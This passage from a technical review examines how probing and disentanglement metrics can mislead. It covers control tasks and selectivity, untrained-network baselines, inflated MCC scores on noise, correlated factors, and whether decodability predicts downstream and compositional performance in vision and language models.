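| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random tags. A probe that can memorise most of the vocabulary might also have memorised the real tags, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered the score on the real task. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, since learning a rule takes fewer examples than memorising a list. Dropout, which switches off random units during training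 and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help.

On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a more accurate probe was less selective. In the control version, each distinct word had one fixed target, which was itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe reached 89.0 per cent on the real task, with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that ELMo may contain some information about sentence structure that only a nonlinear probe can extract.

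### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the strongest probe available, object to using control tasks at all. A lookup table with no learned weights solves the random-tag task as well as any probe can, by returning the tag each word had in the training data and the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves memorising, since nobody can work out from a rule that "pizza" is a noun.

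Another difficulty is that accuracy on the control task depends on the code as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang ran the same linear probe on three codes, two from the layers of ELMo and one from an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Code | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
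| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

They suggest that the probe relies partly on recognising individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer. The second layer might then represent grammar at least as well as the first, even though the probe is less accurate on it. This is plausible, but it means that selectivity measures both the probe's capacity and how easily a word can be identified from its code.

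The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a code cannot carry information about random labels. Each word determines its random label, so a code that identifies the word also carries information about the label.

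Even a perfect code can produce low selectivity if there are so few kinds of object that a probe can easily memorise random labels. Code A, (s, t), consists of the factors themselves, but it has only four kinds of object, so there are 16 ways to label them at random as 0 or 1. A linear probe can reproduce 14 of these exactly and gets 75 per cent on the other two, for an average of 97 per cent. A decision tree with two tests in a row reproduces all 16. On shape, selectivity is therefore 3 points for the linear probe and zero for the tree.

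Low selectivity is therefore a reason for further checks, not proof that the code lacks the factor. One check is to score the probe only on words absent from its training data, since it can't have memorised their tags. Another is to measure description length, which distinguished real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did in Voita and Titov's tests.

Some recent papers use the word "selectivity" for a weaker test. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, subtracts the accuracy of a probe fitted to shuffled labels from that of the real probe. If the shuffling leaves no pattern to learn, the shuffled-label probe can only match chance on new prompts, so the difference measures how far the real probe beats chance. It does not show whether the real probe could have reached the answer by memorising. The study also uses an untrained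 model as a control.

### What probes find in untrained networks

An untrained control has the same architecture as the encoder but random weights. If the probe and the data stay the same, any difference in score is due to training. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network came within a point of both ELMo layers on parts of speech. On grammatical dependencies it reached 79.9 per cent, compared with 89.7 for ELMo's first layer and 84.5 for its second. However, its word vectors came from ELMo, so only the part of the network that combines words was untrained.

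Random layers can even make a factor easier to decode. No linear probe can decode the colours in code C, (s, s XOR t). But if the code first passes through a wide enough layer of units that compute random weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, a linear probe on the layer's outputs will almost certainly decode colour perfectly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tested a larger version of this, passing two continuous factors through 256 random cosine functions and an untrained two-layer network. With about 100 units in each layer, linear regression recovered both factors almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network of the same width.

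In networks of realistic size, training usually made the factors easier to decode, though sometimes less than one might expect. On a computer-rendered version of MPI3D, Kutluozen and colleagues report an average R² (the share of a factor's variance that the probe explains) of 0.85 for a pre-trained vision transformer and 0.61 for an untrained copy. On dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, the averages were 0.42 and 0.16, and on 3D Shapes the two networks' scores were level.

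The untrained network's score also depended heavily on the probe's penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, the R² for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes was 0.88 for the pre-trained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. A fixed penalty lowers the scores of codes whose useful entries vary little. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty to the data, the untrained network's R² doubled to 0.66.

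They also propose reversing the prediction, so that the factors predict the code. The positions accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in the pre-trained code and 2 per cent in the untrained one, a difference that the ordinary probe understated. But on dSprites and MPI3D the reversed score was higher for the untrained network, whose codes varied along only a few directions. The reversed score therefore does not reliably separate trained from untrained networks either.

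In language models, whether a trained network gives better decoding scores than a random one depends on the property being decoded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies. The sentiment of film reviews could be decoded from every layer of BERT more accurately than by guessing, but no layer beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies by such a margin.

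The paper also tested whether a probe could decode the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's codes for their names. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors. R² was about 0.45 for the word vectors alone and fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers scored clearly above the random copies, so training had made the coordinates easier to decode there.

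Word vectors also appear to explain the results of *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looked for readable features in individual code entries from three larger language models. With chance at 0.50, the untrained versions scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained ones 0.76 to 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers.

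In some fields, training barely changes what a linear probe can decode. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks pre-trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Random weights did at least as well as pre-trained ones in three of six networks on sleep stages and three of six on emotions, but in only one of six on detecting the brain's response to an event. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that the physical and chemical properties of 32,054 molecules were almost as easy to decode from an untrained network's codes as from the trained network's. Yet only the trained network could design promising molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to what training had achieved.

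A trained network's code can contain a factor even if an untrained network also scores high on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about BERT's early and late layers, which contain plenty of information about parts of speech, much of it inherited from the word vectors. An engineer who needs the factor can use the code either way. The comparison with an untrained network matters for claims about what a network has learned, such as grammar or chemistry.

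### Scoring codes built by hand

With a trained encoder, it is hard to tell whether a surprising score comes from the encoder or the metric. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the codes from factor values with a formula instead of training an encoder. They usually draw 1,000 samples of five factors. Since they know exactly what each code contains, they can attribute any misleading score to the metric.

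They concentrate on three metrics. One is D, the modularity score of the DCI framework. Another is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which in their version pairs each factor with a different entry of the code. One computes the correlation of every entry with every factor, ignores the signs, and chooses the pairing with the highest total. With d factors and as many entries,

MCC = (1/d) × max over pairings of Σ |corr(z_j, c_π(j))|,

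where π(j) is the entry paired with factor j. The third metric, R², comes from a probe that predicts each factor from the whole code:

R² = 1 − (probe's mean squared error) / (variance of the factor),

measured on test data and averaged over factors. In the 62 papers on identifiability that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, MCC was the most common metric, with 25 papers, followed by R² with 9 and DCI with 2.

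| Code | MCC | R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry a rescaled factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear mixture of strongly correlated factors | up to 0.97 | 1 | near 0 |
| One of ten independent factors kept, nine lost | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pure noise, half as many entries as samples | 0.83 | about 0 | somewhat above 0 |

R² has the most sensible values in the table, but it doesn't distinguish mixed codes from separated ones. A linear probe can undo any invertible linear mixture, so codes A and B both have an R² of 1. Measuring whether an encoder separates the factors requires another metric, and both alternatives have serious faults.

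MCC should be low for mixed codes, but correlations between the factors can raise it. Take two factors with correlation ρ and the code (z₁ + ½z₂, ½z₁ + z₂). The correlation between each factor and its partner entry is

(1 + ½ρ) / √(1¼ + ρ).

The MCC is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, even though the code mixes the factors just as much in both cases. The score rises because a mixture of two nearly identical factors is nearly identical to each of them, so MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that it also approaches 1 as ρ approaches −1.

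Correlated factors make MCC too high for most mixtures, but code B, (s + t, s − t), is an exception. Its MCC falls from 0.71 with independent factors to 0.60 when ρ is 0.9, because the difference s − t correlates less with either factor as ρ rises.

D has a different weakness. It weights each entry by its total importance, so factors missing from the code don't affect the average. If nine of ten factors are missing, the remaining entry predicts only the tenth, which looks like perfect separation.

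This result depends on how one calculates the importances. In the version of D by Eastwood and colleagues, the importances for each factor add up to 1 even if the probe predicts that factor badly. If a code had a single entry, that entry would then be equally important for all ten factors, and D would be 0. This difference may explain why *Who Guards the Guardians?* describes D in one caption as declining when factors disappear, but in its proof and summary as staying at 1.

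Long codes can also make scores misleading. Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors into longer and longer codes. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many entries as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every entry was still a mixture. MCC, by contrast, was too low on codes that spread each factor over several entries of its own, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. It fell from about 0.85 with two entries per factor to 0.65 with ten, although one could still recover every factor.

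### Why noise can look like a match

Pure noise scores 0.83 because the method searches for the best match among many candidates. If an entry of the code is unrelated to a factor, their true correlation is zero, but the correlation measured on n examples varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 100 examples, a chance correlation of 0.1 is ordinary.

MCC does not use an ordinary entry, however. It looks among all m entries for a good partner for each factor. The largest of m random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. The best entry for a factor therefore has a correlation of about √(2 log m / n). If there are many more entries than factors, nearly every factor can have such a partner, and so for pure noise

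MCC ≈ √(2 log m / n).

The formula does not include the number of factors, because each added factor adds another search of the same kind without changing the average result. Joshi and colleagues compare the formula with what they observed when there were as many entries as factors.

| Entries divided by samples | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
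| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

The observed scores are much higher than the formula predicts. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that work badly in small samples, but that seems insufficient. The values in the formula column correspond to 10 entries and between 10 and 100 samples. With 10 entries and 20 samples, noise would reach an average correlation of only about 0.43, even if every factor were matched to its best entry and several factors could share one. The derivation supports the claim that noise can produce a substantial MCC, but not the figure of 0.83.

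They conclude that the ratio of entries to samples governs the inflation, and their practical rule is to consider MCC unreliable once that ratio reaches 0.1. But the formula contains the logarithm of m, so the number of samples matters far more than the length of the code. With 1,000 entries and 2,000 samples, the ratio is again 0.5, but the formula gives 0.08. For a language model with 4,096 entries and 400 samples, the ratio is above 10 and the formula gives 0.20. The rule is probably too strict for long codes and too lenient for short codes with only a few dozen samples.

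R² avoids the problem because it is measured on separate test data. A probe may find chance patterns in noise, but they don't recur in new examples, so its predictions on those examples are no better than always guessing the average. MCC is computed on the same samples used to choose the best pairs. Choosing the pairs on one half of the data and measuring their correlations on the other half would remove most of the inflation.

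### Reading one factor through another

Separate test data do not help when the factors themselves are correlated. Suppose an encoder discards colour completely and keeps only shape, so that its code is s. The dataset contains 1,000 objects:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 450 | 50 |
| Spheres | 50 | 450 |

A probe can predict "red" for every cube and "blue" for every sphere and be right 90 per cent of the time, even though the code has no entry for colour. Its R² is 0.64, and the code carries 0.53 bits of information about colour. The noisy code D, which does have an entry for colour, would get the same three figures for colour in the balanced dataset. Test images from the same collection would give the same result, because shape and colour would be correlated in them too.

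The score is correct for this dataset, where an object's shape gives some information about its colour. It does not show that the encoder responds to colour, since painting a cube blue would leave its code unchanged. The same probe would be right half the time in a dataset where shape and colour are independent, and usually wrong in one where most cubes are blue and most spheres are red.

The same effect weakens the one clear advantage R² had in the experiment with lost factors. With independent factors, an encoder that keeps one of two has an average R² of 0.5. If the factors have a correlation of 0.8, as in the table above, the average is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. In their experiments, Joshi and colleagues found that R² was higher than the share of factors kept whenever the factors were correlated.

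Exact relationships between factors can also make a complete code look incomplete. In an electrical circuit, voltage is the product of current and resistance, so an encoder that keeps only current and resistance loses no information. But a probe can recover the voltage only if it can learn to multiply them. When Joshi and colleagues tested a relationship of this kind, their nonlinear probe did not learn it, and R² fell as though the encoder had discarded an independent factor.

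Holding the suspected source fixed can reveal indirect reading. Among cubes, the code s is the same for every object, so a probe cannot rank blue cubes above red ones, and its AUC for colour is 0.5. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the reasoning.

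The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. These labels preserve the link between position and success but no other pattern. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores. Another control gives every state at a given position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words.

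### Controls for a decoding experiment

The simplest control is to replace the codes with random numbers. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a metric should give a random code its lowest possible score, but several metrics score it higher. Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every metric on a random code with the same number of entries, samples and factors as the real one. If the random code has an MCC of 0.3, an encoder with an MCC of 0.4 is only 0.1 above that baseline.

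Comparisons with untrained encoders need more than one set of random weights. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, which is larger than many of the gains from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends computing the probe's score for B random networks, counting the number k that score at least as well as the trained one, and reporting

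p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

This p-value estimates how often a random network would score at least as well as the trained one. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 random networks, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.0099 with 100. Researchers should tune the probe separately for the untrained networks, given how much this changed Kutluozen and colleagues' results. They should also say which weights they randomised, because randomising all of them tests the whole network, while keeping the trained word vectors isolates what the later layers add.

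Having many more samples than code entries protects against chance matches and makes a linear probe less likely to overfit. Benchmarks such as MPI3D easily meet this condition, with a million images and codes of 10 or 500 numbers. Studies of language models often do not meet it, because the codes have thousands of entries and labels are expensive.

The best way to avoid decoding one factor through another is to use a dataset in which the factors vary independently, such as MPI3D or Cars3D. With existing data, a researcher can discard examples until the factors balance, but this can lose much of the data. The 1,000 objects above include only 50 blue cubes and 50 red spheres, so a balanced set has 50 of each kind, or 200 in all. Balancing also works only for recorded factors. If the blue objects were photographed under a brighter lamp and nobody recorded that, a probe could still decode the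 lamp's brightness and appear to decode the colour.

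## Whether decodability predicts performance on new tasks and combinations

Controls like these can establish that a high decoding score comes from the code. But few products have to predict the factors of a benchmark, such as the height of a camera. For an engineer choosing between encoders, decoding scores are useful only if the codes that score well also work well for other tasks, or for objects that combine the factors in new ways.

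### Explicitness and later tasks

Eastwood and colleagues tested whether their scores predict performance on later tasks. They trained 30 encoders on MPI3D, using ordinary autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs with codes of 10 or 50 numbers and five random seeds for each combination. They computed D, C, I and E for every code, then trained new low-capacity probes on 14 further tasks and averaged the results. The new probes were linear when the scores were computed with neural networks, and forests with a depth of at most 10 when the scores were computed with random forests. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with average performance across the 30 codes.

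| Probes | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Random forests | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The correlation of 0.28 for C looks like a misprint. The paper gives it a p-value of 0.9, which would fit a correlation close to zero, and the separate correlations for the two types of task are 0.04 and 0.00.

With neural networks, explicitness (E) predicts performance almost perfectly, while modularity (D) and compactness (C) predict very little. This makes sense for linear probes, which do as well on the mixed code B, (s + t, s − t), as on code A, (s, t), so putting the factors in separate entries doesn't help them.

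With forests, D predicts performance almost as well as E, and slightly better if only the rankings of the codes are compared (0.81 against 0.78). Trees test one entry of the code at a time, which favours codes that separate the factors. Whether modularity adds anything to decodability therefore depends partly on what kind of model will use the code.

The correlation of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because the tasks are very close to decoding itself. Seven of them ask for weighted sums of the factors, with random weights, and the other seven ask whether a particular factor is above its median. Suppose a task is to predict y = Σ m_j z_j, and ẑ_j is the best linear prediction of factor j from the code. The best linear prediction of y is then Σ m_j ẑ_j, and its error is

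Σ m_j (z_j − ẑ_j),

which is the same weighted sum of the errors on the factors. A code from which a linear probe recovers every factor cannot fail such a task. E, in turn, depends heavily on how well the linear probe does, since that probe is the first point on the loss-capacity curve. A large part of the correlation is therefore built in.

Code length may account for some of the rest. Longer codes tend to do better on E and with linear probes, so the difference between codes of 10 and 50 numbers could produce a high correlation even if E ranked codes of equal length poorly. Eastwood and colleagues compare E only with D, C and I, so their results don't show whether it predicts performance better than the linear probe's error on the factors, which is simpler to compute.

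A task that combines factors in a nonlinear way can reverse the ranking. Suppose the task is to pick out blue cubes and red spheres, the objects for which s XOR t is 1. A linear probe does this perfectly from code C, (s, s XOR t), whose second entry is the answer. From code A it gets at most 75 per cent, although code A is more explicit about shape and colour. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often simply assume a link between decoding the factors and performing tasks such as object classification. They suggest drawing the loss-capacity curve for the task of interest instead.

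### Learning from fewer examples

Before E existed, most of the debate was about disentanglement as a whole. Its advocates expected models to need fewer labelled examples to learn a task from a disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues tested this on more than 14,000 trained models, covering six training methods and eight datasets. They predicted each factor from the code with logistic regression and with boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained these predictors on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

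Efficiency was defined as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Across the datasets, codes with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was Shapes3D with boosted trees, where codes with a higher D did better with 100 examples. This fits the random forest result above.

A bad code can score well on this ratio because extra examples do not help, a weakness Locatello and colleagues noticed in some of their results. For example, a code from which a classifier gets 30 per cent right with 100 examples and 31 per cent with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.97. A code that takes the classifier from 60 to 90 per cent has an efficiency of only 0.67, even though the classifier is more accurate with it at both sizes.

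Accuracy itself correlated with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants and to some extent on Shapes3D, but weakly or not at all on other datasets such as Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether the correlation arose because separating the factors helped or because the scores partly measured how informative the codes were. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the negative result, because their training methods did not reliably produce disentangled codes and predicting one factor at a time depends little on how a code is organised.

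### Puzzles about several images

Comparing images should depend more on decodability. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) built puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. Between one and three factors stay constant within each row. For example, a row might show three objects of the same colour against the same background. The solver must work out from the two complete rows which factors stay constant, then choose the missing image from six candidates.

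They trained 360 encoders on single images from modified versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's codes, for a total of 3,600. These networks compare the images in pairs and score each candidate answer. Each one trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles at each step.

For roughly the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate. The best predictors were two scores that test how a code behaves when one factor stays fixed and the others vary. D was a slightly weaker predictor, and scores that mainly measure compactness were weaker still. By 100,000 steps these correlations had largely disappeared, and how well the encoder reconstructed its images predicted accuracy much better. With enough training, the networks apparently learned to use badly organised codes, but they could not recover information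 that the codes lacked.

The paper describes the early phase as learning from few samples, but 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles. The result concerns the speed of learning over hundreds of thousands of examples and is weak evidence about learning from a few hundred.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues also ask whether disentanglement explains such benefits. Several disentanglement scores, including D, are computed from models trained to predict the factors, so they may reward codes that are easy to decode as well as codes that separate the factors. Decoding accuracy correlated with success on the puzzles, both for logistic regression and for boosted trees. But the study correlates each score with success separately, so it cannot show whether disentanglement or ease of decoding explains the benefits.

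A direct test would be to take a well-separated code, rotate it so that every entry mixes several factors, and train the reasoning networks again. Linear decodability would be unchanged, so if the networks learned more slowly, the loss of modularity would be the cause. They might learn more slowly because with code A, a network can check whether two objects have the same colour by comparing their second entries, whereas with code B it first has to learn to subtract one entry from the other. But a single layer can learn that subtraction, so the benefit of modularity might be small.

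### Training on cubes and testing on spheres

In all these studies, the later tasks involve the same kinds of objects as the training data. A code might also have to support decoding for combinations of factors absent from the probe's training data. Neuroscientists test this with *cross-condition generalisation*. They train a linear probe for one factor under some values of another factor, then test it under the remaining values. For example, one could train a probe for colour on cubes only and test it on spheres. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used this method to study activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

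A code can pass an ordinary decoding test but fail this one completely. An example is a new code, F = (s, t, 3 × (s XOR t)).

| Object | Code F |
|---|---|
| Red cube | (0, 0, 0) |
| Blue cube | (0, 1, 3) |
| Red sphere | (1, 0, 3) |
| Blue sphere | (1, 1, 0) |

A linear probe trained on all four kinds of object can read shape from the first entry and colour from the second, so mean AUC and InfoE are both 1. If the training set contains only cubes, the probe is trained on just two codes, (0, 0, 0) for red and (0, 1, 3) for blue. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between them, so the probe classifies an object as blue when c₂ + 3c₃ exceeds 5. A red sphere scores 9 and a blue sphere scores 1, so the probe gets every sphere wrong. It relies mostly on the third entry, which separates the cubes by the widest margin but has the opposite relation to colour in spheres, and this reversal cannot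 be learned from cubes alone.

The next table shows the results of the same test on the earlier codes. It also includes a code with four entries, one for each kind of object. The entry for the object's kind is 1 and the others are 0.

| Code | Colour accuracy, trained on all objects | Colour accuracy on spheres, trained on cubes |
|---|---|---|
| A: (s, t) | 100% | 100% |
| B: (s + t, s − t) | 100% | 100% |
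| C: (s, s XOR t) | 75% | 0% |
| D: noisy (s, t) | 90% | 90% |
| F: (s, t, 3 × (s XOR t)) | 100% | 0% |
| One entry per kind of object | 100% | 50% |

When each kind has its own entry, a probe trained on cubes learns nothing about the two entries for spheres, so it gives the same answer for every sphere and is right half the time. Code B passes the test even though its D is 0, so cross-condition generalisation does not require each factor to have its own entries.

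Codes A and B pass because changing an object's colour has the same effect on the code for cubes and for spheres. In code A, going from red to blue always adds (0, 1), and in code B it always adds (1, −1). In code F it adds (0, 1, 3) for cubes but (0, 1, −3) for spheres. When every factor makes its own fixed contribution and the code is the sum of these contributions, one can work out the code of an unseen combination from others:

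blue sphere = red sphere − red cube + blue cube.

For code B this gives (1, 1) − (0, 0) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is correct. For code F it gives (1, 1, 6) instead of (1, 1, 0).

An additive code can still fail if the contributions are not at right angles. In the code (2s + t, t), changing a cube to a sphere adds (2, 0) and changing red to blue adds (1, 1). A probe trained on cubes classifies an object as blue when c₁ + c₂ exceeds 1. Red spheres score 2 and blue spheres score 4, so it classifies every sphere as blue. Its AUC on spheres is still 1 because blue spheres score higher than red ones, and only the threshold is wrong.

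The size of the entries also affects the result. If the third entry of code F were 0.3 × (s XOR t), the same method would put most of the weight on the second entry and classify every sphere correctly, even though the two versions of code F have the same information and the same ordinary linear accuracy. A failure in this test therefore shows that a probe trained in a particular way relies on something that does not carry over. A different linear probe might still decode the factor in both conditions.

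### New combinations in vision models

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) questioned researchers' hope that disentangled codes would handle new combinations well, and later work by Montero's group extended the tests. According to the summary in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), they found that more disentanglement does not necessarily lead to better generalisation to new combinations. The 2025 paper also notes that the tests covered only networks trained without labels and networks that represent each object in a separate slot, and that they left out just one corner of the space of combinations. A test image could therefore match a training image on all but one of the relevant factors, which should make generalisation easier and so gives the failures more weight.

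According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), Montero's later work found that a highly disentangled model can still fail on new combinations of factors when the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The paper says the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation is still unclear.

More recent studies examine the additive structure of codes A and B rather than disentanglement scores. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) arrange two factors with n values each in an n-by-n grid and train a network on only k combinations for each value. With ten shapes, ten colours and k = 2, the network trains on 20 combinations and has to recognise the other 80. They measure decodability separately, by training linear probes on balanced data from the whole grid. A code like F would get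 a perfect decodability score but might still fail on the unseen combinations.

When Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch, accuracy on new combinations improved with more factor values and more combinations in the training data, but not with more images of the same combinations. With little variety, the networks picked up misleading cues. With moderate variety, their codes distinguished the factor values but were not additive. The codes became additive only with high variety. Uselis and colleagues also prove that, if a code is additive, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation to all the others.

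They then tested four pre-trained image encoders: a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, two versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They trained every probe on part of the grid. Accuracy on the unseen combinations was better than guessing but imperfect, which suggests that the codes are only partly additive. The procedure favoured the encoders, because the researchers chose the best of several probe designs and used the test results to decide which version of each probe to keep.

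The same group later asked what a code must be like if probes do generalise to every new combination. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) require that a linear probe trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the others correctly, and that probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities. For factors with two values and probes trained by gradient descent, they prove that the code must then be additive, with the contributions of different factors at right angles.

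The proof covers two kinds of training set. The first contains just over half of all combinations. The second contains one starting combination plus one more for each factor, in which only that factor changes. With seven two-valued factors, there are 128 combinations, of which the first kind contains 65 and the second contains 8.

Code B has the required form because shape adds (1, 1) and colour adds (1, −1), which are at right angles. The theorem therefore supports a weaker separation than D measures, in which each factor has its own direction but not necessarily its own entry. The theorem also requires more than linear decodability, since codes F and (2s + t, t) are linearly decodable but lack the required form.

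The requirement that all probes assign the same probabilities is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. Real encoders meet the conditions only in part. They found that the codes of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, is trained on images and captions) were partly additive, with nearly perpendicular contributions. Models whose codes had more of this structure were more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation agrees with the theorem, but it does not show that the structure causes the accuracy, because the models also differ in other ways.

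Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, ran a related test that altered the images instead of leaving out combinations. They trained probes to predict the average hue, saturation or brightness of ordinary photographs, then shifted one of these properties and measured how much worse the probes for the other two became. The probes on DINO's codes became only a little worse. Those on two other encoders, a supervised vision transformer and I-JEPA, became much worse for most pairs of properties.

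The effects were not always mutual. With SimCLR, a probe for brightness still worked well when saturation changed, but a probe for saturation did not when brightness changed. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because an image with very little saturation is almost grey and has little hue to predict. Plachouras and colleagues conclude that encoders with similar probe accuracy can differ greatly in how their codes respond to such changes.

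### Probing with sparse features

Researchers have also used language models to test whether a more separated code helps. If each feature of a sparse autoencoder stands for a single concept, a probe that uses only a handful of features should be able to learn a concept from fewer or messier examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

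Most of the results are for the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the original code, including logistic regression, boosted trees and small neural networks.

To avoid favouring either side, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding sparse features to the options improved results on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse features brought no meaningful average gain when training data were scarce (as few as two examples) or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some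 labels were wrong, sparse features did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. When they combined sparse features from all the words in a text, these features beat the standard methods on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. But the standard methods were still using only the last word. When they could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

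The original codes were evidently explicit enough for these tasks that rewriting them did not help a linear probe. Mueller and colleagues found higher I and E scores for sparse features than for the original codes, but higher scores need not make a practical difference. The probing result is not conclusive evidence against separation itself, because sparse autoencoders reconstruct the original code imperfectly and may lose information that a probe could have used. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a small advantage over ordinary linear probing.

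Eight of the tasks had test data that differed from the training data, for instance in language. On these, logistic regression on the original code generally performed better than sparse features did. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They also translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, and the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

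This is cross-condition generalisation with language as the second factor. The feature seems closer to representing an English phrase than living rooms, although someone with only the English data would have concluded that it represents living rooms. A high decoding score does not show which of the two a feature represents unless the test data include cases where only one of them is present.

Sparse features did have one advantage, on sentences with doubtful labels. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the combined vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. This may be because logistic regression was trained on the original labels, including any mistakes, whereas the feature came from an autoencoder trained without labels. But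 logistic regression could also be used to find suspicious labels, so sparse features were not essential for this.

### Identical outputs from different networks

Even perfect performance on every possible input does not determine how a network is organised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each unit's activity across all positions can also be displayed as a picture, so a person can see how the network builds up the image.

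The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, with no fixed target. The second network had the same layers but started from new random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture of a skull. The two pictures are practically identical, but the units inside the networks look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The second network's layers contain irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

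Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull's mouth taller or close one eye without altering the rest of the skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry.
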